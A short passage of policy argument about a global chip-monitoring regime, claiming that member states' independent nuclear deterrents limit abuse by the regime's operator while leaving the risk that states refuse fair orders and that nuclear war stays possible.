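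The surest limit on the operator of a global monitoring system is for member countries to keep enough force of their own to resist it. Inspectors can count chips just as well in a country that has missile submarines. A country with a second-strike nuclear force can refuse an abusive order, whereas an operator with a monopoly on force could override that refusal. But the country can also refuse a fair order, and the danger of nuclear war remains.
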